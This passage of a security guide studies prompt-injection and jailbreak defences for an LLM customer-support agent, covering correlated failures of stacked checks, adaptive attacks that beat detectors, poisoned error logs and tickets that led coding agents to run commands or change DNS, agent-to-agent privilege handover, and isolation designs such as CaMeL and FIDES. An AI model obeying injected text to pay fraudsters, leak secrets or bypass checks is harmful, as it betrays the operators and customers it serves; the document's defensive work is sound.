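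The support agent's rules could go out of date in the same way. If the company adds a tool for cancelling subscriptions and nobody writes rules for it, the rule layer won't protect that tool, even if the layer is independent of the judge. Each new tool therefore needs its own test cases.

### Why similar checks fail together

Two checks can fail together without sharing any flaw. Suppose 20 in every 100 attacks are hard to recognise, and each check misses half of the hard ones at random and none of the rest. Each check then misses 10% of all attacks. Multiplying those rates suggests that both will miss 1% of attacks, but both will miss a quarter of the 20 hard ones, or 5% of all attacks. Yang found roughly this gap between the two judges.

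Software engineers faced this problem in multiversion programming, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that their versions will not fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make the versions fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran an experiment to test whether versions fail independently, and Yang reports that they did not.

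It is unclear how much of the judges' overlap comes from the difficulty of the cases. Yang's estimates range from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how one scores difficulty and counts referrals, and Yang does not treat the remainder as proof of a shared flaw. The joint miss rate is just as high whatever the cause, but the cause affects the choice of remedy. An action that is hard for one chat model to recognise may well be hard for another, while a check that looks at different evidence might catch it easily.

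*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same question for seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content its developers meant it to refuse. An automated attacker adapted its prompts to each defence in turn, using 100 harmful requests. The August 2026 version reports a positive φ for all fifteen measurable pairs of defences, from 0.30 to 0.75, and attributes most of the overlap to the difficulty of the requests.

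A revised version further weakens the case for shared flaws. It reports that an earlier version used the same random numbers when attacking different defences, so the attacker could repeat one search and break through in the same places. With separate searches, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the fifteen pairs that did not include the strongest defence. But when Alotaibi and colleagues attacked the same model several times with no defence, the average φ between two runs was 0.62, so the defences failed together about as much as two attacks on an undefended model succeed together. Controlling for request difficulty removed 71% of the association on the main model and 34% on a second model that refuses more readily.

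The revised study also tested attacks against whole stacks of defences, which measures the effect of extra layers more directly. The strongest of the seven defences was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and replies. Without it, the best single defence let 64.7% of attacks through. All six remaining defences together let through 57.3%, so the five extra layers reduced the attack success rate by 7.4 percentage points. When the six were tested separately, all of them failed on the same 47% of requests, so even an estimate that allows for overlap was too optimistic.

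The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks. It let through 19% from another kind of attacker, a language model that rewrites its own prompts, even though this attacker made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A miss rate measured against one kind of attack may therefore be a poor predictor of the miss rate against another.

Extra layers also block legitimate requests, because any single layer can refuse one. The full stack of seven refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the model alone. These were small, old models under jailbreak attack, so the percentages will not apply to a modern support agent, but its refusals will still accumulate in the same way. If the company runs four checks that each wrongly block 2% of legitimate refunds, together they will block between 2% and 8%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

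### Attackers who adapt to the checks

Yang's harmful actions were a fixed set, and nobody rewrote them to get past the checks, as a real attacker could. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to their original papers, most of the 12 defences almost never let an attack through. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that reword the prompt let through as little as 1% of the standard attacks in a public test set, but more than 95% of the tailored ones.

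Four of the 12 defences were detectors that flag suspicious text, as the support agent's injection classifier does. An automated attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The attack had access to each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a company need not reveal. But human attackers in a contest with more than 500 participants also broke every defence they tried, and some of them had little feedback.

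Many of the successful injections read like ordinary business messages, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag genuine messages. This is especially a problem for a support desk, where a fraudulent refund ticket looks much like an honest one.

Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined, but at least three of the four detectors they used were small classifiers built in the same way. Their result is therefore strong evidence against stacking similar detectors, and weaker evidence about stacking different kinds of checks. They still recommend detectors as a low-overhead way to stop careless or opportunistic attacks.

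*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result from Zhan and colleagues, who tested eight defences against indirect injection and broke each of them more than half the time. The paper argues that checks with different mechanisms would be harder to beat, because an attacker has to evade them all at once. That is plausible, but Yang's results cannot confirm it, because a score near 2 on fixed cases doesn't show that the layers would stop an attacker who looks for actions they all miss. As Yang points out, an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and can also write text that both passes the rules and persuades the judge.

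A newer experiment offers some support for checks outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended systems with an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking a reply for a secret is a narrower task than deciding whether a refund request is honest, so the company should not expect a refund check to do as well.

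Models have improved since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests, and the best models of July 2026 resisted most attackers even after fifteen attempts. An injection has to get past the detector and then make the model follow it, so fewer attacks would probably succeed against such a model with a detector in front of it than in those tests. Multiplying the detector's published miss rate by the model's would still be a mistake, because an attacker can tailor one message to defeat both.

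### Testing the layers on the same cases

The company can find out what each check adds by running all of them on the same cases:

1. Collect several hundred harmful cases and a similar number of legitimate ones. Each case needs the incoming ticket as well as the action that the model proposes, because the classifier reads only the ticket and the other two checks examine only the action.
2. Run every check on every case, even if another check has already blocked it, and record whether it blocked the action, allowed it or sent it to a person.
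3. For each check, count the harmful actions that it caught and all the others missed. Count its false alarms on the legitimate cases in the same way.
4. Run the assembled stack from end to end, since Alotaibi and colleagues found that separate results understate both the attacks and the refusals.

The records should also include which model version each judge used. In Yang's study, requests for Claude Opus 5 went to the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was the model name logged for each call. A company that does not log the name could mistake the effect of a different model for the effect of its own changes.

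Suppose the support agent's three automated checks give these results on 500 harmful cases:

| Check | Misses by itself | Caught by this check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | 60 | 2 |
| LLM judge | 50 | 6 |
| Rule layer | 100 | 23 |

Twelve cases get past all three checks, ten times the number predicted by multiplying their miss rates. The rule layer adds the most protection, even though it has the highest miss rate. The classifier and the judge miss the same 35 cases, so together they provide as much protection as 1.2 layers, with a lower bound of 1.04.

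The company is now considering a second LLM judge from another supplier. The judge misses only 45 of the 500 cases, fewer than any existing check, but catches just 2 of the 12 that currently get through. An alternative is a small program in the payment system that compares each refund with the original charge and the account that paid it. The program doesn't read emails, so by itself it would miss 350 of the 500 cases, but it catches 7 of the 12. The company should add the program instead of the second judge. If it already had the second judge, it should replace that judge with the program, which would also save the cost and delay of a model call on every action.

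The classifier alone stopped only two attacks, but that is weak evidence for removing it. With so few cases, the true share of attacks that only the classifier stops could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The classifier also flags crude attacks before the model reads them, and it may be cheap to run. The decision to keep it should depend on its false alarms. Small test sets make such decisions harder. Across 129 harmful cases in one of Yang's collections, the rule layer and a judge never missed the same action, so the results could not show which judge worked better with the rule layer.

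After the fixed test, the company should have people attack the complete stack, giving them a full description of every check and time to revise their attempts. Each successful attack becomes a new test case, but a week without one does not show that the stack is secure. The company can also slow real attacks by limiting how many tickets one sender may file and by keeping the checks' verdicts and scores out of its replies.

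## How can attacker-controlled text reach a system that acts?

The support agent's injection classifier scans tickets and web pages because the designers expected hostile text there. An attacker's text can also reach the agent through unscanned content, such as a note the agent saved weeks earlier. A reviewer finds these routes by tracing text from sources, where attacker-controlled content enters, to sinks, the actions or stores where its influence does harm.

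### Drawing the map

1. List the sources. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, count any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content, including a tool that retrieves the agent's own memories. The support agent takes in outside text through tickets, web pages, indexed documents and the fields of the customer database.
2. List the sinks. The support agent has five: refunds, emails, replies on tickets, requests for web pages, and writes to memory.
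3. List every store, program and other agent that text can pass through on the way.
4. Draw an arrow wherever the software lets text move from one item to another, even if nobody intended it to.
5. Mark who can write to each source, and carry those marks forward along the arrows.
6. Start at each source, follow every arrow, and write down each route that ends at a sink.
7. For each route, record a decision to forbid it, restrict it or accept it, with a reason and the name of the person who decided.

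The fifth step corrects a common mistake about stores. According to the company's access list, only the agent can write to its memory. But the agent writes notes about tickets, so anyone who can file a ticket can influence memory. If D(n) is the set of people who can write to item n directly, the full set of people who can influence it is:

W(n) = D(n) ∪ W(m₁) ∪ W(m₂) ∪ …

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the items with an arrow into n. The reviewer applies this rule repeatedly until no set grows. For the support agent's memory, D is empty, but W includes everyone who can file a ticket or publish a page that the agent reads.

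Memory also adds a loop to the map, because the model both writes to memory and reads from it. A search that never visits the same item twice will end, but it misses every route that goes from the model into memory and back to the model. The reviewer can avoid this by drawing the agent twice, once for the present run and once for a later one.

Anything in the prompt can influence any tool call, so the model connects every source to every sink. Four sources and five sinks make 20 routes within one run, and memory adds another 20 that end in a later run. The reviewer can group routes that pass through the same checks and could do the same harm. Two routes between the same source and sink need separate decisions if one skips a check.

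Part of the support agent's map looks like this:

| Route | Who can write to the source | Possible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket → model → refund | Anyone who can file a ticket | A fraudster receives money | Restrict: limits on each refund and on the daily total |
| Ticket → model → email | Anyone who can file a ticket | A stranger receives customer records | Restrict: the mail service looks up the recipient |
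| Ticket → model → reply on the same ticket | Anyone who can file a ticket | The writer gets his own text back | Accept |
| Web page → model → refund | Anyone who can publish a page | A fraudster receives money | Forbid: a run that has read a web page has no refund tool |
| Web page → model → request for another page | Anyone who can publish a page | Records leave inside the requested address | None recorded |
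| Ticket → model → memory → later run → refund | Anyone who could file a ticket at any earlier date | A fraudster receives money weeks later | None recorded |

The last two routes are unclassified paths, which the reviewer treats as hostile. The reviewer assumes an attacker is already using them, and the company keeps them closed until somebody makes a decision.

Suppose a user at a client firm falsely mentions in a ticket that the software company has agreed to return his firm's $180 setup fee on request. The agent answers the question he asked and saves a note that the firm can have its setup fee back. Three weeks later he asks for the money, and the agent finds the note and pays.

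The classifier had nothing to flag in March because the ticket contained a false statement but no instruction. The classifier also does not read notes from memory. The judge and the rule layer receive a refund below $200 that matches the company's records, and no staff member sees it. The refund limits cap the loss, but the person who set them assumed that the ticket and the refund would be in the same run. Memory also provides a way around the rule that a run cannot issue refunds after it reads a web page. One run reads the page and saves a note, and a later run that has read no web page still has its refund tool.

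### Two quick screens

A company with dozens of agents needs to decide which to map first. Barak Sternberg of Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, advised companies in an interview with TechSpective (2026) to start with the tools that read public, untrusted data. Two well-known screening methods use a few more criteria.

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the "lethal trifecta" of an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls the content can get such an agent to send them the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

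Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, covers more kinds of harm. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised, and Meta suggests human approval or another reliable form of validation.

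The support agent has all three properties on both lists, so it fails both screens. A pass is less informative, as three simpler designs show:

| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads tickets and issues refunds, but cannot send anything out | Passes | Fails |
| Reads web pages and edits the public help pages, with no private data | Passes | Passes |
| Saves notes from tickets in one session and issues refunds from those notes in another | Passes | Passes, if the reviewer counts the notes as trusted |

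The trifecta covers only data theft, so an agent that can pay a fraudster can pass it. The Rule of Two flags that design, but it allows an agent that a stranger's web page could trick into filling the company's help pages with false instructions. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so if a reviewer treats the agent's memory as trusted, the two sessions in the setup-fee fraud will each look harmless.

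Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands, so human approval is also a weak exception to the rule. Both screens take only minutes and are still useful for finding designs that need immediate attention, but they don't identify which route needs a decision.

### Logs and error reports

Outsiders can write much of the content of a log, even though engineers tend to think of it as their own record of what happened. For example, any website that uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software, includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors without logging in. Anyone can use the same key to file a false report. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet disclosed in June 2026 that coding agents asked to fix unresolved errors would read such a report and run a command from it with the developer's permissions.

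Tenet reported an 85% success rate in controlled tests against Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* adds that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one string instead.

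Tenet also told the agents, in their system prompts, to treat tool output as untrusted, but the agents still ran the code. Sternberg argues that an agent investigating a problem regards the proposed fix as its own conclusion, so it doesn't apply the warning about external data. Tenet has not shown that this is the cause, but the failure is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a text can outweigh its label.

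In August 2026 Tenet extended the work to other logs. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a case involving Cloudflare, which filters web traffic. Cloudflare's firewall blocks a hostile request and copies its text into a log. When a company's analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the attacker's text and changes the company's DNS settings, which direct visitors to its servers. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* explains that the attacker could then reroute the company's web traffic and email. The agent can do this without sending out any private data, so a check for the trifecta would miss it.

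Datadog, a monitoring service, had a similar weakness. Tenet found more than 2,700 publicly exposed Datadog keys. It used one type of false alert to make Claude Code run a command and disclose cloud credentials.

The success rates come from a company that sells a defence, so a reviewer should not expect the same rates elsewhere. The reviewer can be more confident that the routes exist, because this follows from who can write to the logs, and Sentry does not dispute it.

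The support agent's logs contain ticket text. If an engineer asks a coding agent to read those logs and find out why refunds are failing, a stranger's ticket can influence an agent that runs commands on the engineer's computer. The company's map did not include this route because another team owns the coding agent. The queue of tickets flagged by the injection classifier needs the same attention, because any assistant the company uses to summarise it reads the most hostile text the company receives.

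### When one agent trusts another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle requests and incidents. Its AI agents, called Now Assist, can find one another and pass on tasks they cannot finish alone. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested what an outsider could do with this feature by supplying text.

According to AppOmni, Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's, and left instructions in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then asked a ticket-sorting agent to process it. That agent recruited a more powerful agent that could read and edit records, and the contents of a restricted ticket appeared in the user's own ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out and to give a user administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

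The agents had the authority to do all this because, by default, they run with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction. This made them confused deputies for whoever wrote the ticket. Three default settings made the handover possible: the language model supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined one team, and each agent was discoverable.

ServiceNow's security staff confirmed to AppOmni that these behaviours were intended, and updated the documentation. Costello agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Customers therefore cannot wait for a patch and have to decide whether to allow the route.

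A reviewer who draws only the workflows that designers built will miss this kind of handover. The map needs an arrow in each direction between any two agents that the platform allows to call each other, so a team of n agents has n(n − 1) arrows, or 56 for eight agents. AppOmni recommends separate teams for separate tasks. Two teams of four would have 24 arrows in total, with none from the ticket-sorting team to a team that edits records. AppOmni also advises running powerful tools in a supervised mode, where a person reviews each action. It sells a monitoring product for these agents, but its main remedies are settings that ServiceNow customers already have.

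Tenet found a similar handover at Sentry. Sentry's agent, Seer, read a false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer's output then ran the attacker's code. A reviewer who marks Seer's output as coming from Sentry would classify that route as safe. The rule for W(n) instead marks the output as coming from everyone who can file an error report, however much Seer has reworded it.

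### Approvals that are safe only on their own

Attacker-controlled text can reach a system that acts through a series of decisions that are each reasonable. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which sells automated penetration testing, looked for such routes in coding agents that respond to pull requests, the changes that outsiders propose to a software project. He tested Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents on the vendors' own code repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* gives his account.

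In the simplest version, the agent reads a pull request and proposes a command. The harness approves the command because it only reads information, then posts the output, including secrets, on the public discussion page by default. According to Anthropic's own analysis, quoted in Mitchell (2026), *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat*, the exposure could affect the repository token and "any workflow-injected secrets".

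Anthropic patched each finding and paid a bounty for it, but Meged says he learned from each patch where the boundary had moved. In the last round he recovered secrets without making an outbound connection to an attacker, writing anything or leaving a log entry. In Google's Gemini CLI, the harness failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a workflow trusted files that the previous stage could leave in a shared workspace. Novee has a commercial interest in such findings, but Anthropic's bounties and Google's advisory, which has the maximum severity score of 10.0, support the claim that the flaws were real.

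Meged advises tracing whatever the agent produces or can influence to every later stage with different privileges. On the map, this means marking who can read each destination as well as who can write to each source. A reviewer also has to apply the trifecta more broadly than its wording suggests. Costello's restricted ticket never left ServiceNow, and the coding agent's output went to the project's own page, but the attacker could read the result in both cases.

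The support agent has the same problem on a route that the company accepted. A stranger who files a ticket in a client firm's name could receive that firm's invoices in the reply, because the run that handles the ticket can also query the customer database, and the harness posts the reply automatically. The checks readily approve these queries because queries don't change any data. The route seemed harmless when the company assumed that a ticket's writer would only get their own text back. The company should change the decision from "accept" to "restrict", and record which data each reply may contain and who must have proved their identity first.

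### Text that nobody asked to read

Many chat and ticketing programs automatically fetch a link's title and description to show a preview. If the harness adds that preview to the prompt, the owner of the linked page can put text in the prompt even though no user asked the agent to open the page. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a test agent that previews links and gave it pages with instructions in their titles, descriptions and text. The user always asked the agent to summarise the page.

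The agent sent out sensitive data in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks because the answer could be an ordinary summary while the data left in a separate web request. Lan and colleagues also split the data across several requests, which reduced the leakage visible in any single request by 73% and got past simple filters for outgoing data.

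The 89% result is weak evidence about current commercial agents, because the test used a small model with seven billion parameters, a minimal system prompt, and sensitive data placed directly in the prompt. The missed leaks are more relevant, because checking only the final answer misses data sent in a web request, whichever model makes it. Designers therefore need to decide separately whether text on one web page may lead the support agent to request another. If the ticketing software previews links, anyone who files a ticket can also choose which page the agent reads.

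Attacker-controlled text can bypass the model. Mitchell reports that Gemini CLI could trust configuration files and environment variables before the model received its first prompt, which let code run before the sandbox started. Google has patched the flaw. The list of sources should therefore include everything the harness loads at start-up, not only text that reaches the prompt.

### Checking the map against records of real runs

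A map drawn from design documents shows the routes the designers know about. Records of the agent's actions can reveal others, but someone has to work out which text influenced which action.

Engineers use taint tracking for ordinary programs. The software labels data from an untrusted source, adds the label to any copy of that data or result computed from it, and raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a sink. This works because every copy and calculation is visible. A language model reads labelled and unlabelled text together and writes new text, with no visible step connecting each output word to a particular input. A tracker could label everything the model writes after reading a ticket, but then every refund and email would carry the label. It could instead look for copied words, but it would miss paraphrases like the one in the setup-fee fraud, where the ticket claimed that the company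 had "agreed to return" a fee and the agent's note said that the firm "may have" it back.

Cai and colleagues built an auditor called NeuroTaint for this problem. It examines the records after a run and works back from each sink:

1. It links every source to the later tool calls that its text could have reached. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the source labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the text.
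2. It looks for the source's content in the sink's inputs, such as the body of an email. It checks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. To compare meaning, it uses lists of numbers, as a retrieval index does. It also compares the sink with small pieces of the source, because one hostile paragraph has little effect on the average meaning of a long page.
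3. If it finds no shared content, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call had the source contained something neutral. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

The third check matters because hostile text can cause an action without appearing in it. A false policy in an email might make an agent forward customers' messages to a stranger, and the forwarded messages would contain none of the policy's words. This check is also the least certain, because the model predicts what the agent would have done and estimates its own confidence, which nobody has calibrated against real outcomes.

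Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. They designed half of the scenarios so that text from the source would influence the sink.

| Evidence needed to find the route | Scenarios | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marker | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| A small piece of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| Change in the agent's decision | 40 | 37 |

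NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 routes and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. FIDES, a system that applies information-flow rules to agents, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. But the two systems performed almost identically on two sets of tests written by other researchers. Those tests measure whether an action was unsafe, not whether a source influenced it, so the evidence for NeuroTaint's large advantage comes only from Cai and colleagues' own scenarios. NeuroTaint detected the smallest share of routes on Mem0, a program that gives agents long-term memory, finding seven of ten. Ten cases are too few to establish a weakness, but the support agent's delayed refund is a route of this type.

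False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than in the test. At the test's rates, if 10 of every 1,000 runs contained a route missing from the company's map, NeuroTaint would find about 9 of them and raise about 79 false alarms. A second model can help separate the real routes from the false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed NeuroTaint's 203 reports, it dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the 187 real routes.

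NeuroTaint reports influence but does not determine whether it was harmful. It should therefore also report the bookkeeper's legitimate $120 refund, because the agent would not have issued it without her ticket. NeuroTaint also works after the event, so stopping a payment requires a control that acts during the run.

For a design review, the company can check the map by running the auditor on a few hundred past tickets, listing each pair of source and sink that appears, and looking for pairs or intermediate stores that the map lacks. An engineer should confirm each new route in the software and then add it to the map as an unclassified path. The company still needs the map because an unused route leaves no record for the auditor to find.

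## How can such a path be closed or made safe?

The company has not yet decided what to do about two routes on the support agent's map. A web page can lead the agent to request another page, and a false statement in a ticket can stay in the agent's memory and cause a refund weeks later. Forbidding both routes would be safest, but the agent would lose functions that customers use. The table lists the company's options from strongest to weakest, assuming each works as designed.

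| Remedy | On the support agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the source or the sink | Runs that issue refunds cannot read memory | Use another route to the same harm |
| Give the part that reads hostile text no tools | One model reads tickets and another requests actions | Falsify the text that the reader passes on |
| Pass only typed, bounded values | The reader returns a yes or no, or picks an invoice from a list | Make the reader pick the wrong value |
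| Label data and refuse forbidden flows | The refund tool rejects an amount that came from a ticket | Use flows that the policy permits, or data with the wrong label |
| Require approval at the sink | A member of staff accepts or refuses each refund | Mislead the approver or wear them down |
| Detect and log | A classifier flags tickets, and the company keeps records | Word the attack to escape the classifier, or finish before anyone reads the log |

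Removing a tool works even if nobody recognises the attack. Labels work only if the data is labelled correctly, and human approval works only if the reviewer judges each request correctly.

### Removing a source or a sink

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Brauchler described an assistant that can check the weather and buy products. If the weather service's reply contains an instruction to buy a book, the assistant may buy it. One of his remedies is to change which tools the model can use based on the text in its prompt, so that an assistant that has read outside text can no longer make purchases.

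The support agent already loses its refund tool after reading a web page, but text from the page can still reach a later refund run through memory. The simplest repair is to give refund runs no access to memory. The agent then can't act on a genuine promise the company made in an earlier ticket, so staff have to handle those cases.

To keep the model from writing web addresses, the company can have the harness keep a fixed list of pages, from which the model picks one by number. The model then cannot put customer records in an address. An attacker who can edit a listed page can still show the agent false text.

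*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version called the action selector. The model turns a customer's request into one of a few predefined actions, such as sending a link to the password settings, and never receives the result. A hostile request can only trigger an action on the list, so the list must contain nothing harmful. This suits password questions, but not a billing dispute that the agent has to investigate.

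### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, the two work together through a piece of ordinary software called the orchestrator:

1. The privileged model receives a trusted request and decides what to do.
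2. When it needs something from an untrusted document, it asks the quarantined model to extract it.
3. The orchestrator stores the answer in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name.
4. The privileged model requests a tool call with that name as an argument.
5. The orchestrator puts in the real value as it makes the call.

These designs usually assume the user is trusted and the danger comes from documents. But the support agent's user is whoever filed the ticket, so the company has to use its own standing instructions as the trusted request and treat the whole ticket as data.

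The separation prevents an injected instruction from adding a tool call, but an attacker can still change what a planned call contains. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the content of the email but not its recipient.

Private data can leak in the same way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan in which the quarantined model reads private notes and drafts a reply. An injection makes the model copy the notes into the reply, which the plan then sends, so the attacker doesn't need to add a tool call.

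Limiting the type of value that crosses the boundary reduces this influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches files for invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, so a hostile file can at most be mistaken for an invoice. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for a yes or no and under 8 bits for a choice from 200 invoices. That is too little to carry a written instruction, but a wrong choice can still do harm, and an attacker who files many tickets can influence many choices.

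### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the dual-LLM pattern by having the privileged model write a program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe how it works and reran it:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the trusted request, before the system reads any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter runs the program, which calls the quarantined model wherever it needs to process untrusted text.
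3. The interpreter attaches labels to values that record where they came from and who may receive them, and carries the labels through each calculation.
4. Before each sensitive tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and refuses a forbidden call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time instead. The planner can read any tool result that is no more restricted than what it has already read. FIDES stores every other result in a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool, send to a quarantined model, or open. Opening a variable adds its label to the planner's context, which restricts what the planner may do for the rest of the run. FIDES checks the policy before every tool call.

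Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the software combines data, it joins the labels with an operation written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U

Joining two lists of readers keeps only the people on both. Suppose the bookkeeper, her manager and the support staff may read the ticket, and the bookkeeper, the support staff and an auditor may read the invoice. Only the bookkeeper and the support staff may then read a summary of both.

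Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. An agent may take an action with consequences only if the call and all its arguments are labelled T (trusted). It may send a message only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers for the data in it.

These checks do not stop every leak. FIDES does not track what an attacker could infer from the order of tool calls. CaMeL does follow branches in its program, and it labels a variable as secret if the program changes it after testing a secret. But Garby and colleagues found that if the test comes out the other way and the program leaves the variable alone, the variable stays public, even though its unchanged value reveals the result of the test.

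### A refund amount taken from a ticket

The support agent's refund tool needs a client firm and an amount. The harness takes the firm from the sender's login, so that value is trusted. Suppose the company's instructions tell the agent to look for a double charge whenever a logged-in customer files a ticket, whatever the ticket says. The result then depends on who reads the ticket and where the $120 comes from:

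| Design | Decision to refund | Firm | Amount | Join | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner reads the ticket | U | T | U | U | Refused |
| A quarantined model extracts the amount from the ticket | T | T | U | U | Refused |
| A program finds the double charge in the payment records | T | T | T | T | Allowed |

If the planner reads the ticket, the policy blocks honest and fraudulent refunds alike. Moving the reading to a quarantined model makes the decision trusted, but a stranger still wrote the amount. The policy allows the bookkeeper's refund only when the amount comes from records that customers can't edit. The company has to label those records field by field, because a payment record can contain both a trusted amount and an untrusted customer comment.

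The same calculation stops the setup-fee fraud. The agent derived its note that the firm can have its $180 back from a ticket, so the note has the label U. When a later run takes the amount from the note, T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U and the tool rejects the call. This works even though the note contains no instruction and doesn't repeat the ticket's wording. The memory store has to save the label with the note, or a run three weeks later will treat the note as trusted.

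The company may prefer to look for double charges only when a ticket is about billing. A quarantined model would have to decide whether it is, and its answer would be untrusted. FIDES can record a value's type with its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted text. An attacker could then trigger the search but not invent a double charge. Costa and colleagues did not use this exception in their evaluation, so their results do not show how safe it is.

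### What the defences cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, along with injections that try to hijack them. Costa and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with FIDES, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for both:

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
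| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |

Adding policy checks to the ordinary agent stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES recovered some of that loss by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. Hiding the text was not enough on its own, since FIDES let 21 injections through without policy checks. The injection counts leave out cases that AgentDojo misjudged.

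GPT-4o caused part of the performance loss because it often mishandled variables. Switching to OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The tasks themselves caused another part, since many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

The zero in the last column depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't have a list of the fields its attackers will use, so it has to work out the labels from its map.

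Reports differ on how many tasks an agent can complete with CaMeL. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites a figure of 77% of AgentDojo tasks from CaMeL's developers, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without attacks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

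Garby and colleagues' rerun suggests that the policy's strictness explains much of the difference. CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policy checks on and about twice as many with them off. A company that reads that one of these systems causes only a small drop in completed tasks should therefore find out whether the checks were on and what they forbade.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks for scoring an undefended agent as if someone had approved every action, when commercial agents such as GitHub Copilot ask a person before they do anything with consequences. Kolluri and colleagues instead counted the tasks that agents finished with no approvals. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needs approval for each consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, their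 extension of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies, finished 59.1%.

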